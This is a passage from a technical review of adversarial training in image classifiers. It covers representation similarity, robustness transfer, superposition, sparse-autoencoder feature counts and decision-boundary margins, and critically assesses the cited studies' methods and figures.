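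Srinivas and Bordt found this kind of robustness in networks trained with PGD, a penalty on the gradient's size, or randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of the input. Networks with more of it tended to have more readable gradients. They also proved that an ideal classifier, one that makes as few errors as the data allow, would have this robustness. But more robustness isn't always better. They describe three regimes, in which robustness is weak, matches the ideal classifier's, or is excessive, and find that the regime affects both accuracy and readability.

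Readable gradients are good evidence that the output has become less sensitive to unnatural changes, but they are weak evidence about the representation because the gradient describes the network as a whole. If the final representation still contained a fragile texture feature but the last layer gave it zero weight, the feature wouldn't show up in the gradient.

### Comparing networks layer by layer

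Comparing layers directly is difficult because the neurons of separately trained networks don't match up one to one, and layers differ in size. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how two layers arrange the same set of images. Let $X$ hold one layer's activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ hold the other layer's. After subtracting each column's mean,

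$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation, reflection and overall scale, and 0 if every neuron in one layer is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other.

CKA mostly reflects the properties that vary most. Suppose one layer records an object's class as $+3$ or $-3$ and its texture as $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common, while a second layer records only the class. Their CKA is 0.99, despite the missing texture. If the first layer recorded both properties at equal strength, the score would be 0.71. Adversarial training could therefore remove a weakly represented but useful feature and still leave CKA high.

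*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses CKA to compare ordinary networks with networks trained against ten-step PGD. The comparisons cover a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on two small subsets of ImageNet.

Cianfarani and colleagues first compared the layers within each network. In an ordinary network, the layers form blocks, with high similarity within each block and low similarity between blocks. In a robust network, the blocks almost disappear, and even layers far apart arrange the images in similar ways. The effect grows with the training budget, and making the network up to ten times wider barely changes it. They suggest that robust training is so demanding that it uses up the network's capacity, leaving the layers less specialised.

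In one comparison, the internal representations of ordinary and robust networks had very low similarity. Earlier layers differed as well as the final one. When both kinds of network processed adversarial examples built on a robust network, their similarity dropped sharply right after the first layer.

Cianfarani and colleagues used this drop to explain why adversarial examples built on robust networks rarely fool ordinary ones. Ordinary networks were 73–79% accurate on examples built on the widest robust network, while the two narrower ordinary networks were only 15% and 4% accurate on examples built on the widest ordinary network. But the two kinds of network also represent clean images differently, so a low similarity score on perturbed images doesn't show that the perturbation caused the difference.

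In a third comparison, Cianfarani and colleagues located where an attack takes effect by measuring how similar each layer's activations were for clean images and their attacked copies. In ordinary networks, the similarity stayed high through the early layers (up to a third of the network) and then fell to nearly zero at the output. In robust networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers, out of roughly 80 in the CIFAR-10 network.

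Early layers show high similarity partly because the attack changes the image only slightly and the first layers' representations stay close to the image. A small early change could still matter a great deal if later layers amplify it, but CKA would barely detect it. Attacks can also succeed when similarity is high. The robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones, although its activations for clean and attacked images were similar through most of its layers.

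Early layers also settle sooner during training than later ones. After ten epochs, the first two of the Wide ResNet's three blocks were close to their final state, in both ordinary and robust training. The later layers kept changing, sometimes sharply from one epoch to the next, and moved away from their earlier state after about epoch 30, when the loss on attacked validation images began to rise. Cianfarani and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting mainly affects the deeper layers. Their inference that early layers do similar work in ordinary and robust networks is less well supported, because layers can settle equally early on different features, and their own direct comparison found large differences.

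### Does robustness survive new final layers?

CKA can show that layers differ, but not which differences protect the network. To test this, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, took adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last few layers to random weights, and retrained only those layers on clean images. They then measured robust accuracy with twenty-step PGD.

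Networks stayed robust when Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the deepest part. Replacing just the final linear layer and the normalisation layer before it made the networks slightly more robust. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes mainly from the deep features that the frozen layers compute.

This result helps to settle whether adversarial training removes fragile features from the final representation or only teaches the last layer to ignore them. If the features were still there, ordinary training of a new last layer should start using them again, because they help to classify clean images, and robustness should fall. Suppose instead that an attack can move the final representation only by a small amount $\Delta h$. The gap between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ then changes by at most

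$$\|W_i - W_j\|_2\,\|\Delta h\|_2$$

where $W_i$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $i$. Any last layer with wide enough score gaps and moderate weights will be robust, however it was trained. The experiment favours this second possibility, although the representation could still contain fragile features too weak for the new layer to use.

Robust early layers aren't enough on their own. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that accuracy and robustness both fell sharply when Shafahi and colleagues retrained more of the network. *CARTL* (2021) describes a similar limit when a robust network is transferred to a new task, such as from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Retraining the last few layers on the new task raised both clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy kept rising as more layers were retrained, but robustness quickly fell to almost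 nothing.

This is probably because several retrained layers can build new fragile features out of robust ones, by combining small changes that a single linear layer would leave small. This agrees with the finding that networks trained on images rebuilt from a robust network become vulnerable again. Adversarial training has to shape most of the network but can leave out the last layer.

### Alike, but no closer to the brain

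Engstrom and colleagues suggested that adversarial training pushes networks towards features like those that people use. Qian, Geisler and Wei tested a version of this idea in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), using recordings from two macaque monkeys. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight classes while electrodes recorded from V4 and IT, two areas of the visual cortex involved in recognising objects.

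For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, Qian and colleagues found the direction in a network's final representation that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction shows how strongly the network's activations favour one class over the other. They did the same with the neural recordings, then correlated the two sets of positions across images. A high correlation means that the cars closest to planes in the network also tend to be the closest in the recordings. They also corrected for noise, which would otherwise make the correlation too low.

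| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | about 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 ± 0.09 |

Robust networks with different architectures agree with one another more than the two monkeys agree with each other, but robust networks agree much less with ordinary networks. They match the monkeys no better than ordinary networks do. Among the ordinary networks, those with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to match the monkeys better (a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match). Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so from this trend alone one might expect robust networks to match the monkeys better than they did.

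Qian and colleagues interpret the agreement among robust networks as convergence on a common solution, but the networks' similar training procedures could explain some of it. The comparison with the brain used only two animals and 100 neurons from each, and objects may not mean the same to monkeys as to people. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the idea that networks whose inverted images look right to people must also classify images the way primates do.

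### Stable representations and robust accuracy

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* reports that ranking defences by robustness and ranking them by the stability of their representations can give opposite orders. If adversarial training protected a network by stabilising its representation, the most robust network should also have the most stable one. The researchers trained 48 small networks, each with two hidden layers, on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets.

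The study measured stability by how far an attack moves an image's final representation, divided by the typical distance between the representations of two clean images. It first compressed the representations to three dimensions with M-PHATE, which tries to preserve both close and distant relationships between points. The networks trained against the study's "L∞" attack lost the least accuracy to the attack they had trained on, but at the three largest attack budgets their representations moved the furthest on average across all three attacks.

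The reversal comes from the choice of attacks. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget. The "L∞" attack scales the input gradient $g$ instead of taking its sign. It changes the image by $\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_\infty$, so only the pixel with the steepest slope moves by the full budget. Both attacks stay within the same per-pixel limit, but the second perturbation had only about a quarter of the L2 length of the first. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM, so the networks trained on it were tested against a weaker attack.

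The study's results at 16 levels show what happens when all the networks face the same attack. ("Scaled" refers to the weak "L∞" attack, and the L2 networks trained with a budget of 1.0.)

| Training attack | Accuracy lost to the training attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under scaled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.6% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 18.6 points | 72.1% | 86.6% |
| L2 | 22.0 points | 68.4% | 86.5% |
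| Scaled | 8.9 points | 53.1% | 82.1% |

Of the three defences, training on the scaled attack produces the least accurate networks under FGSM and even under the scaled attack itself, although these networks have the best results in the first column. By both accuracy and stability, FGSM training gives the most protection and training on the scaled attack gives the least.

Accuracy under attack and the stability of the representation still don't improve in proportion. Under FGSM at 32 levels, training on the scaled attack prevented only a quarter as much accuracy loss as FGSM training did, but more than half as much movement of the representation. A representation can therefore become much steadier while most attacked images still cross the decision boundary. All the attacks took a single step, so some of the apparent robustness and stability may come from hidden gradients, and a multi-step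 attack could change both measures.

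## Whether robust networks store fewer features

Comparing whole layers does not show how many activation features they store. A layer might become steadier under attack because it stores fewer features, because their directions overlap less, or because the layer responds less to small changes. Only the first two explanations involve superposition.

### How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

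Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a very small network. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction in which the layer stores feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$.

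Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is 0, then $h$ is 0.8, and the network correctly outputs 0.8 and 0. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is 0.6, then $h$ is 0.2, and both outputs are wrong. But if each feature is independently active on only 10% of inputs, both are active on 1% of them, and the arrangement usually works.

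Without the ReLU, sharing never pays. For equally important features, the loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i \left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(W_i\cdot W_j\right)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. The ReLU changes this tradeoff because it sets negative values to zero, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active. A negative bias $b$ can also cancel small positive interference. The network therefore stores more features as they become sparser.

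A stored feature's vector has a length of about 1, and an unstored feature's vector has a length close to 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by $m$ gives features per dimension, the usual measure of superposition in this model.

### How small overlaps add up to an attack

To read feature $j$ from a layer, a network projects the representation onto that feature's direction. If all the directions $v_i$ have length 1, the result is

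$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The sum is the interference.

Suppose that 400 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1 or −0.1. On an ordinary input, perhaps four of them are active at a strength of 0.5. Each shifts the readout of feature $j$ by 0.05 up or down, so the total shift is typically about 0.1, which a bias can remove. An attacker can change all 400 by 0.02, choosing the signs so that every change pushes the readout in the same harmful direction. The readout then moves by 0.8, even though feature $j$ itself hasn't changed.

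The effect is smaller under an L2 budget. The 400 changes have a combined length of 0.4, and changing feature $j$ itself by 0.4 would move its readout by 0.4. In general, an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ can move the readout by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i (v_j\cdot v_i)^2}$$

where the sum includes feature $j$'s overlap with itself, which is 1. In the example the sum is 5, so the best attack moves the readout $\sqrt5$ times as far as it could without superposition, and the squared error grows fivefold. When features spread evenly through the layer, this sum equals the number of features per dimension.

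Elhage and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their experiments with toy models. When attacks could change an input by up to 10% of the average input length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They had to calculate the attacks directly because the gradient was often useless. In very sparse models, the ReLU units output zero 99% of the time, which creates a form of gradient masking.

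### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether real attacks follow the overlaps. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the evidence into $m$ dimensions and then scores the classes. Because the labelling rule is known, they can recalculate the correct label after an attack to see whether the network has made an error or the input has changed class.

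Let $w_i$ be the direction from which the network reads class $i$. In trained networks, the evidence for a class enters the layer along nearly the same direction. The L2 attack that most favours class $t$ over class $s$ then changes the evidence for class $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i\cdot(w_t-w_s)$$

If all the directions are perpendicular, the attack raises the evidence for $t$ and lowers the evidence for $s$ without affecting other classes. If they overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

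The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. Two attacks that don't use the network's gradients also found perturbations similar to the predicted ones, but the match was weaker.

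The close match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the score gap, which PGD follows whether or not features overlap. The formula still helps show how overlap affects the attack. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes no longer changed the evidence for that class.

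They also removed superposition by giving the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This was almost inevitable for this task, because a network that stores each class's evidence separately can compute the same totals as the labelling rule. If it does, any perturbation that changes its answer also changes the correct answer. This is not guaranteed for a network trained on photographs.

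A more informative comparison varies the number of classes and dimensions. The figures are robust accuracy with a budget of 0.2.

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% robust accuracy, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, so crowding must account for most of the difference. Adding classes might also make the task more fragile for other reasons, such as more near-ties between totals.

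The number of features per dimension doesn't determine the attack on its own, though. For example, two layers can each represent three classes in two dimensions, or 1.5 features per dimension, with $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$, but differ in the direction of $w_3$. If $w_3$ points along $(1,1)$, an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If $w_3$ points along $(1,-1)$, the same attack strongly lowers that evidence.

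This dependence on the arrangement could help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one also worked on another. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested photographs with vision transformers that had a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how much each attack pushed towards every class except the original and the target, and compared this with the pattern that the overlaps between class directions predict. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the 0.89 is probably automatic, because with ten classes in a plane, any movement towards one class has to change most of the other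 scores in a pattern set by their angles.

The same networks show that overlap between class directions is not the only cause of vulnerability. Increasing the number of dimensions from two to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under an attack limited to changes of 2 brightness levels rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Earlier layers may still have been in superposition, or the attack may have exploited something else. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

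### Adversarial training in the toy model

If overlap between features makes a network vulnerable, adversarial training might reduce that overlap. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this by training their toy model against the best attack on a randomly chosen feature. Superposition fell, but it disappeared completely only when the attack vectors were 80% as long as the input vectors.

Gorton and Lewis ran a fuller study with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying the chance of a feature being active from 100% down to 10%, and then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. The attack added a little noise to get past the gradient masking, then took one gradient step with an L2 budget of 10% of the input's length. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined in detail,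 the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference between features as the robust one.

Their suggested explanation is that ordinary training minimises the average interference, which can stay low even when features overlap heavily, because most features are inactive most of the time. Adversarial training minimises the worst interference an attacker can cause, which is much higher for the same overlap. They present this as an intuition, not a derivation.

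However, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that features per dimension changes when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. If adversarial training shortened every feature vector from 1 to 0.7, the measure and every overlap $W_i\cdot W_j$ would fall by about half, even though the layer would still hold the same features at the same angles. Adversarial training could favor shorter vectors because they pass on less of a perturbation. Gorton and Lewis also found very similar geometric arrangements in robust and ordinary networks, which is what uniform shortening would produce.

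Measuring the angles between vectors would distinguish shortening from a real change in arrangement. Counting the vectors clearly longer than zero would also help, and Elimadi did this in the same toy model. He treated a feature as dropped if its vector was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels he reports, from 0.78 to 0.90, so adversarial training does more than shorten the vectors.

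But he chose those levels because the effect appears there. At a sparsity of 0.7 or below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 0.98 or above both kept all of them. In this model, adversarial training therefore reduces the number of stored features only when the network is already close to the point where storing another one stops being worthwhile.

### Does the toy model drop non-robust features?

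To test his hypothesis that adversarial training drops non-robust features, Elimadi built data with 100 features. He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and labelled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labelled them non-robust. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 features labelled non-robust. The ordinary network dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

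The match is perfect, but another result seems unlikely given the sizes of the features and the attack. The published code sets values below the sparsity threshold to zero, so at a sparsity of 0.9 every active value lies between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. An average input then has about three active strong features, each between 5.4 and 6, and about seven active weak ones, each between 0.18 and 0.2. The average input length is about 9.4, and the attacker may perturb an input by up to 10% of that, or about 0.94.

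The attacker can erase all seven active weak features with a perturbation of length 0.5, which is below its budget. The same budget can change a strong feature by only about a sixth. The budget is larger at the other three sparsity levels.

Dropping the weak features also increases the loss very little. Because the loss squares the errors, leaving out a strong feature adds 900 times as much to it as leaving out a weak one. All 70 weak features together account for about 0.3% of an average input's squared length.

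The experiment shows that adversarial training removed the weak features, since the ordinary network kept them at two of the sparsity levels. It establishes that a network trained under attack stops storing features much smaller than the attack. It is doubtful that this is the same as dropping non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Their definition requires a feature to predict a label and an attack to reverse that prediction, but the toy model has no labels and only rebuilds its input. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is an approximation. A better test would scale features by many values between 0.2 and 6.0 and check where the network begins to drop them.

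His other experiment also fits the hypothesis badly. In the data without scaling, all 100 features follow the same distribution, so none is more robust than another, yet the adversarially trained network still dropped more of them. A preference for robust features can't explain this, but the harm that interference causes under attack could, as Gorton and Lewis suggested.

Elimadi reports that the dropped features interfered more with others than the kept ones did, which he takes as a further reason for dropping them. But his printed formula for the interference matrix, $WW^\top$, compares hidden units instead of features. $W$ has 20 rows and 100 columns, so $WW^\top$ is 20 by 20, while comparing features requires $W^\top W$, which is 100 by 100. This may be only a misprint, since averaging over kept and dropped features would not work with 20 rows.

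Even with the right matrix, the comparison would be hard to interpret because he first rescaled the vectors to length 1. A dropped feature's vector is almost zero, so rescaling it magnifies whatever direction training left. High interference could then be a result of the feature being dropped rather than the cause.

### Reconstruction error in ImageNet networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate it with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them.

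Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of ResNet-18 networks from the transfer study by Salman and colleagues. One network had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries for each activation vector. For the same number of entries, they rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately. (The paper gives the stages widths of 256 to 2,048, which belong to a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64 to 512, so either the widths or the name of the network must be wrong.)

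They inferred that the robust networks have less superposition. With more superposition, an autoencoder has more features to learn, more of them are active at once, and their overlapping directions make them harder to tell apart, all of which should raise the error. They could think of no other change in the network that would lower it, and argued that having predicted the result counts in favor of their hypothesis.

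Zhang and Zhu's tests with filtered images suggest that robust networks respond little to fine detail. Fewer features might then be active on each image, or a few strong ones might account for most of the activity. Either change could also lower an autoencoder's error, even if features overlap as much as before. Suppose that every feature has its own perpendicular direction, so there is no superposition. If the eight strongest features supply half of the squared length of a typical activation vector, an autoencoder limited to eight entries leaves out about half. If adversarial training raises their share to 95%, the autoencoder leaves out about 5%, so its error falls tenfold with no change in overlap.

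Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations. This prevents differences in overall scale from affecting the error, but it doesn't remove differences in how activity is distributed among features. Their result is therefore good evidence that robust activations are easier to describe with a few directions, but weaker evidence that those directions overlap less.

They also found that attacks activate more dictionary entries. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 entries on average and PGD images activated 351. An attack that nudges many overlapping features at once would have this effect. However, an autoencoder might also use more entries for any activation vector unlike those it was trained on. FGSM images activated only 128, so not every adversarial perturbation causes the increase. Comparing successful attacks with other changes that move the activations equally far would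 show whether interference is responsible.

### Counting features by entropy

Bereska and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly the activity is spread across the dictionary. They add up each entry's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives entry $i$ a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is then

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

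Four entries with equal shares of the activity count as 4 features. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than neurons.

When they applied this to autoencoders trained on toy models, the result correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. They then measured networks trained with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10.

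Adversarial training reduced the feature count in some networks and increased it in others, so robustness does not always require less superposition. The count fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes, mostly in early layers, and as much as doubled on tasks with two. Very narrow networks, with 8 hidden units or filters, lost features on every task, while wide ones, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained features even with ten classes.

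In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of features by up to half in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deep layers. That last increase was smaller in narrower versions and disappeared at a quarter of the normal width.

Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while one without it has to discard features. The general trend supports this, but they list several results that don't fit. Some feature counts rose under moderate adversarial training and fell under stronger training, and some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three. They also cannot explain why the largest drop occurs in different layers in different architectures.

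### Were the budgets unusually large?

Bereska and colleagues give their training budgets as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 26, 51 and 77 brightness levels. A budget of 0.3 is standard for MNIST, where a network can remove the perturbation by thresholding pixel values. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels, or 0.031, and the stated budgets are roughly three to ten times that. A network trained on photographs with such budgets might hardly learn to classify them, and its feature count would then be weak evidence about ordinary robust networks.

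Two details suggest that the CIFAR-10 budgets were smaller than stated. The training attack took ten steps of 2 levels each, so from a clean image it could move a pixel by at most 20 levels, less than the smallest stated budget of 26, though a random start could take it further. These step settings are also common for a budget of 8 levels.

The reported slopes also suggest that the budgets were closer to 8 levels (8/255) than to 0.3. Bereska and colleagues fitted a line to the feature counts as the budget grew, and divided its slope by the ordinary network's count. For a ResNet-18 of double width, the result was close to 80 per unit of budget. This would mean an increase of 24 times the original count at a budget of 0.3, but 2.5 times at 8 levels, which is much closer to the fourfold rise they describe. If the budgets were that small, the deep-layer result applies to networks of the usual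 kind, but the paper's stated range leaves this uncertain.

### Why the two measures can disagree

Gorton and Lewis measured something different from Bereska and colleagues, which may explain why the results from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 seem to conflict. For example, two layers could each have 100 neurons and 100 perpendicular features, so neither has any superposition. In layer A, each image activates 20 features at equal strength, always from the same group of 30. In layer B, each image activates 5 features, and all 100 activate equally often.

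An autoencoder limited to eight entries can rebuild B perfectly but would normally leave out much of A. B therefore appears to have less superposition when measured by reconstruction error, but more when measured by entropy, because it has 100 effective features and A has only 30. If adversarial training turned a layer like A into one like B, both groups would report their result correctly, even though the overlap between features had not changed.

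The entropy measure doesn't use the directions of the features. If a layer's features keep their directions but the layer uses them more evenly, the count rises, as it does from 2.6 to 4 in the example with four entries. The last stage of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so if the count rose fourfold, from 100 effective features to 400, each feature could still have its own dimension. Bereska and colleagues report a fourfold rise relative to the ordinary network's count, so that result alone doesn't show that the layer went into superposition.

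The count also depends on the scale of the activations. Bereska and colleagues train their autoencoders to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the total activity of the entries. For a single feature of strength $s$ with its own direction, the best activity for its entry is $s - 0.05$, or zero if $s$ is below 0.05. If adversarial training doubled all the activations in a layer, weak features could rise above this cut-off, and the count would grow although the layer stored nothing new. Their listed settings don't include the standardisation that Gorton and Lewis used to guard against differences in scale. They warn that the counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and recommend using them only for comparisons under identical settings, but this doesn't solve the problem if the two networks have activations of different sizes.

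Both groups may also be right about superposition. Sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes is hard for a ResNet-18, and Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features there. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which leaves the same architecture more spare capacity. Applying both measures to the same robust and ordinary networks, with standardised activations, would show whether the disagreement comes from the task or from the method.

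That comparison still wouldn't show which features had changed. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one autoencoder jointly on an ordinary network and its adversarially trained counterpart, so that both share a dictionary of features. Researchers could then see whether the robust network had lost features, gained new ones, or kept the same ones but represented them in directions that overlap less. The last outcome would resemble feature purification and could occur even if the number of features stayed the same.

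## How the decision boundary moves

Adversarial training makes a network robust only if the decision boundary ends up further from the data, whatever happens to the network's features. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, measured this distance on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool needed a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.209 against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 3.618 against an adversarially trained one, about 17 times as long.

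### Three ways to widen a margin

The first-order estimate of a margin divides the score gap by the dual norm of its gradient. With several classes, each rival $j$ has its own gap, $g_j = z_y - z_j$, and the margin is the smallest of the estimates:

$$\min_{j\neq y}\; \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x g_j(x)\|_q}$$

DeepFool moves the image by the L2 version of this estimate, recomputes the gaps and gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. It took a median of four rounds on the ordinary ResNet-50 and two on the robust one, so the estimate is more accurate after adversarial training.

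Besides raising the gap or shrinking the gradient, training can change the gradient's direction, which also turns the boundary because the two are perpendicular. Suppose an image has a value of 1 on a strong feature and 0.1 on a weak one, and the opposite class has −1 and −0.1. A linear classifier with weights of 1 and 10 gives the image a score of 2, and its gradient has a length of about 10, so the margin is about 0.2. With weights of 1 and 0, the score falls to 1, but the gradient's length also falls to 1, so the margin rises to 1. The margin is about five times as large because the boundary is now perpendicular to the strong feature's axis.

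A linear classifier whose boundary stays midway between the classes can widen its margin only by rotating the boundary, which changes the relative weight it gives each feature. A deep network can widen its margin in other ways, so a wider margin alone doesn't show that the network uses different features.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) gives evidence that ordinary training raises the smallest margin in the training set, which improves accuracy, but lowers the average margin. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same decline in the average, and finds that it starts later and is less severe under adversarial training.

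### Margins in chosen directions

Margins differ greatly between directions, which an average doesn't show. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured margins along chosen directions by restricting DeepFool to a few at a time.

The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 held only noise. The median margin of a trained network was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise directions. The network's decision boundary cut across the informative direction and barely depended on the other 99.

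Nobody knows in advance which directions are useful for photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split images by spatial frequency. On MNIST and ImageNet, ordinary networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even, which suggests those networks also use fine detail.

Two further experiments suggest that the training data influences the margins. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every MNIST and ImageNet image and trained new networks, the pattern of margins largely swapped too. When they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the margins at those frequencies became very large. The same happened when they took a network already trained on the original images and trained it for a few more epochs on the filtered ones.

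Adversarial training widened the margins at all frequencies, but most at high ones. This fits Zhang and Zhu's finding that PGD-trained networks make little use of fine detail. The larger effect at high frequencies is still surprising, because on CIFAR-10 the training perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with another artificial data set. The two classes differ by a small offset in one direction and alternate every 10 units in another. When the offset was below 0.2, the network learned the alternating pattern and almost ignored the offset. When the offset was above 0.5, the network used only the offset. Changing the offset by a fraction of a unit therefore changed which direction had the small margin.

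This example shows that such jumps occur, but it doesn't explain the direction of the change in photographs. An attack would shrink the offset, returning the network to the alternating pattern and narrowing the margin there. Adversarial training on photographs instead widened the margins in the directions that the attack had left alone.

The boundary can also move a lot in one place and very little elsewhere. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial copies, and trained it a little longer. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack. It changed much less around 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

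### Separating two kinds of error

Moving the boundary away from some images can put it on the wrong side of others. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the two costs explicit by splitting the robust error, which is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong under the best possible attack:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

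The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, based on a twenty-step PGD attack.

The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, TRADES, gives each error its own term. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, it minimises

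$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a decreasing loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$. If some perturbation in the budget flips the prediction, $f(x)$ and $f(x+\delta)$ have opposite signs, their product is negative, and the term on the right is at least 1. Its average is therefore never below the boundary error. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness.

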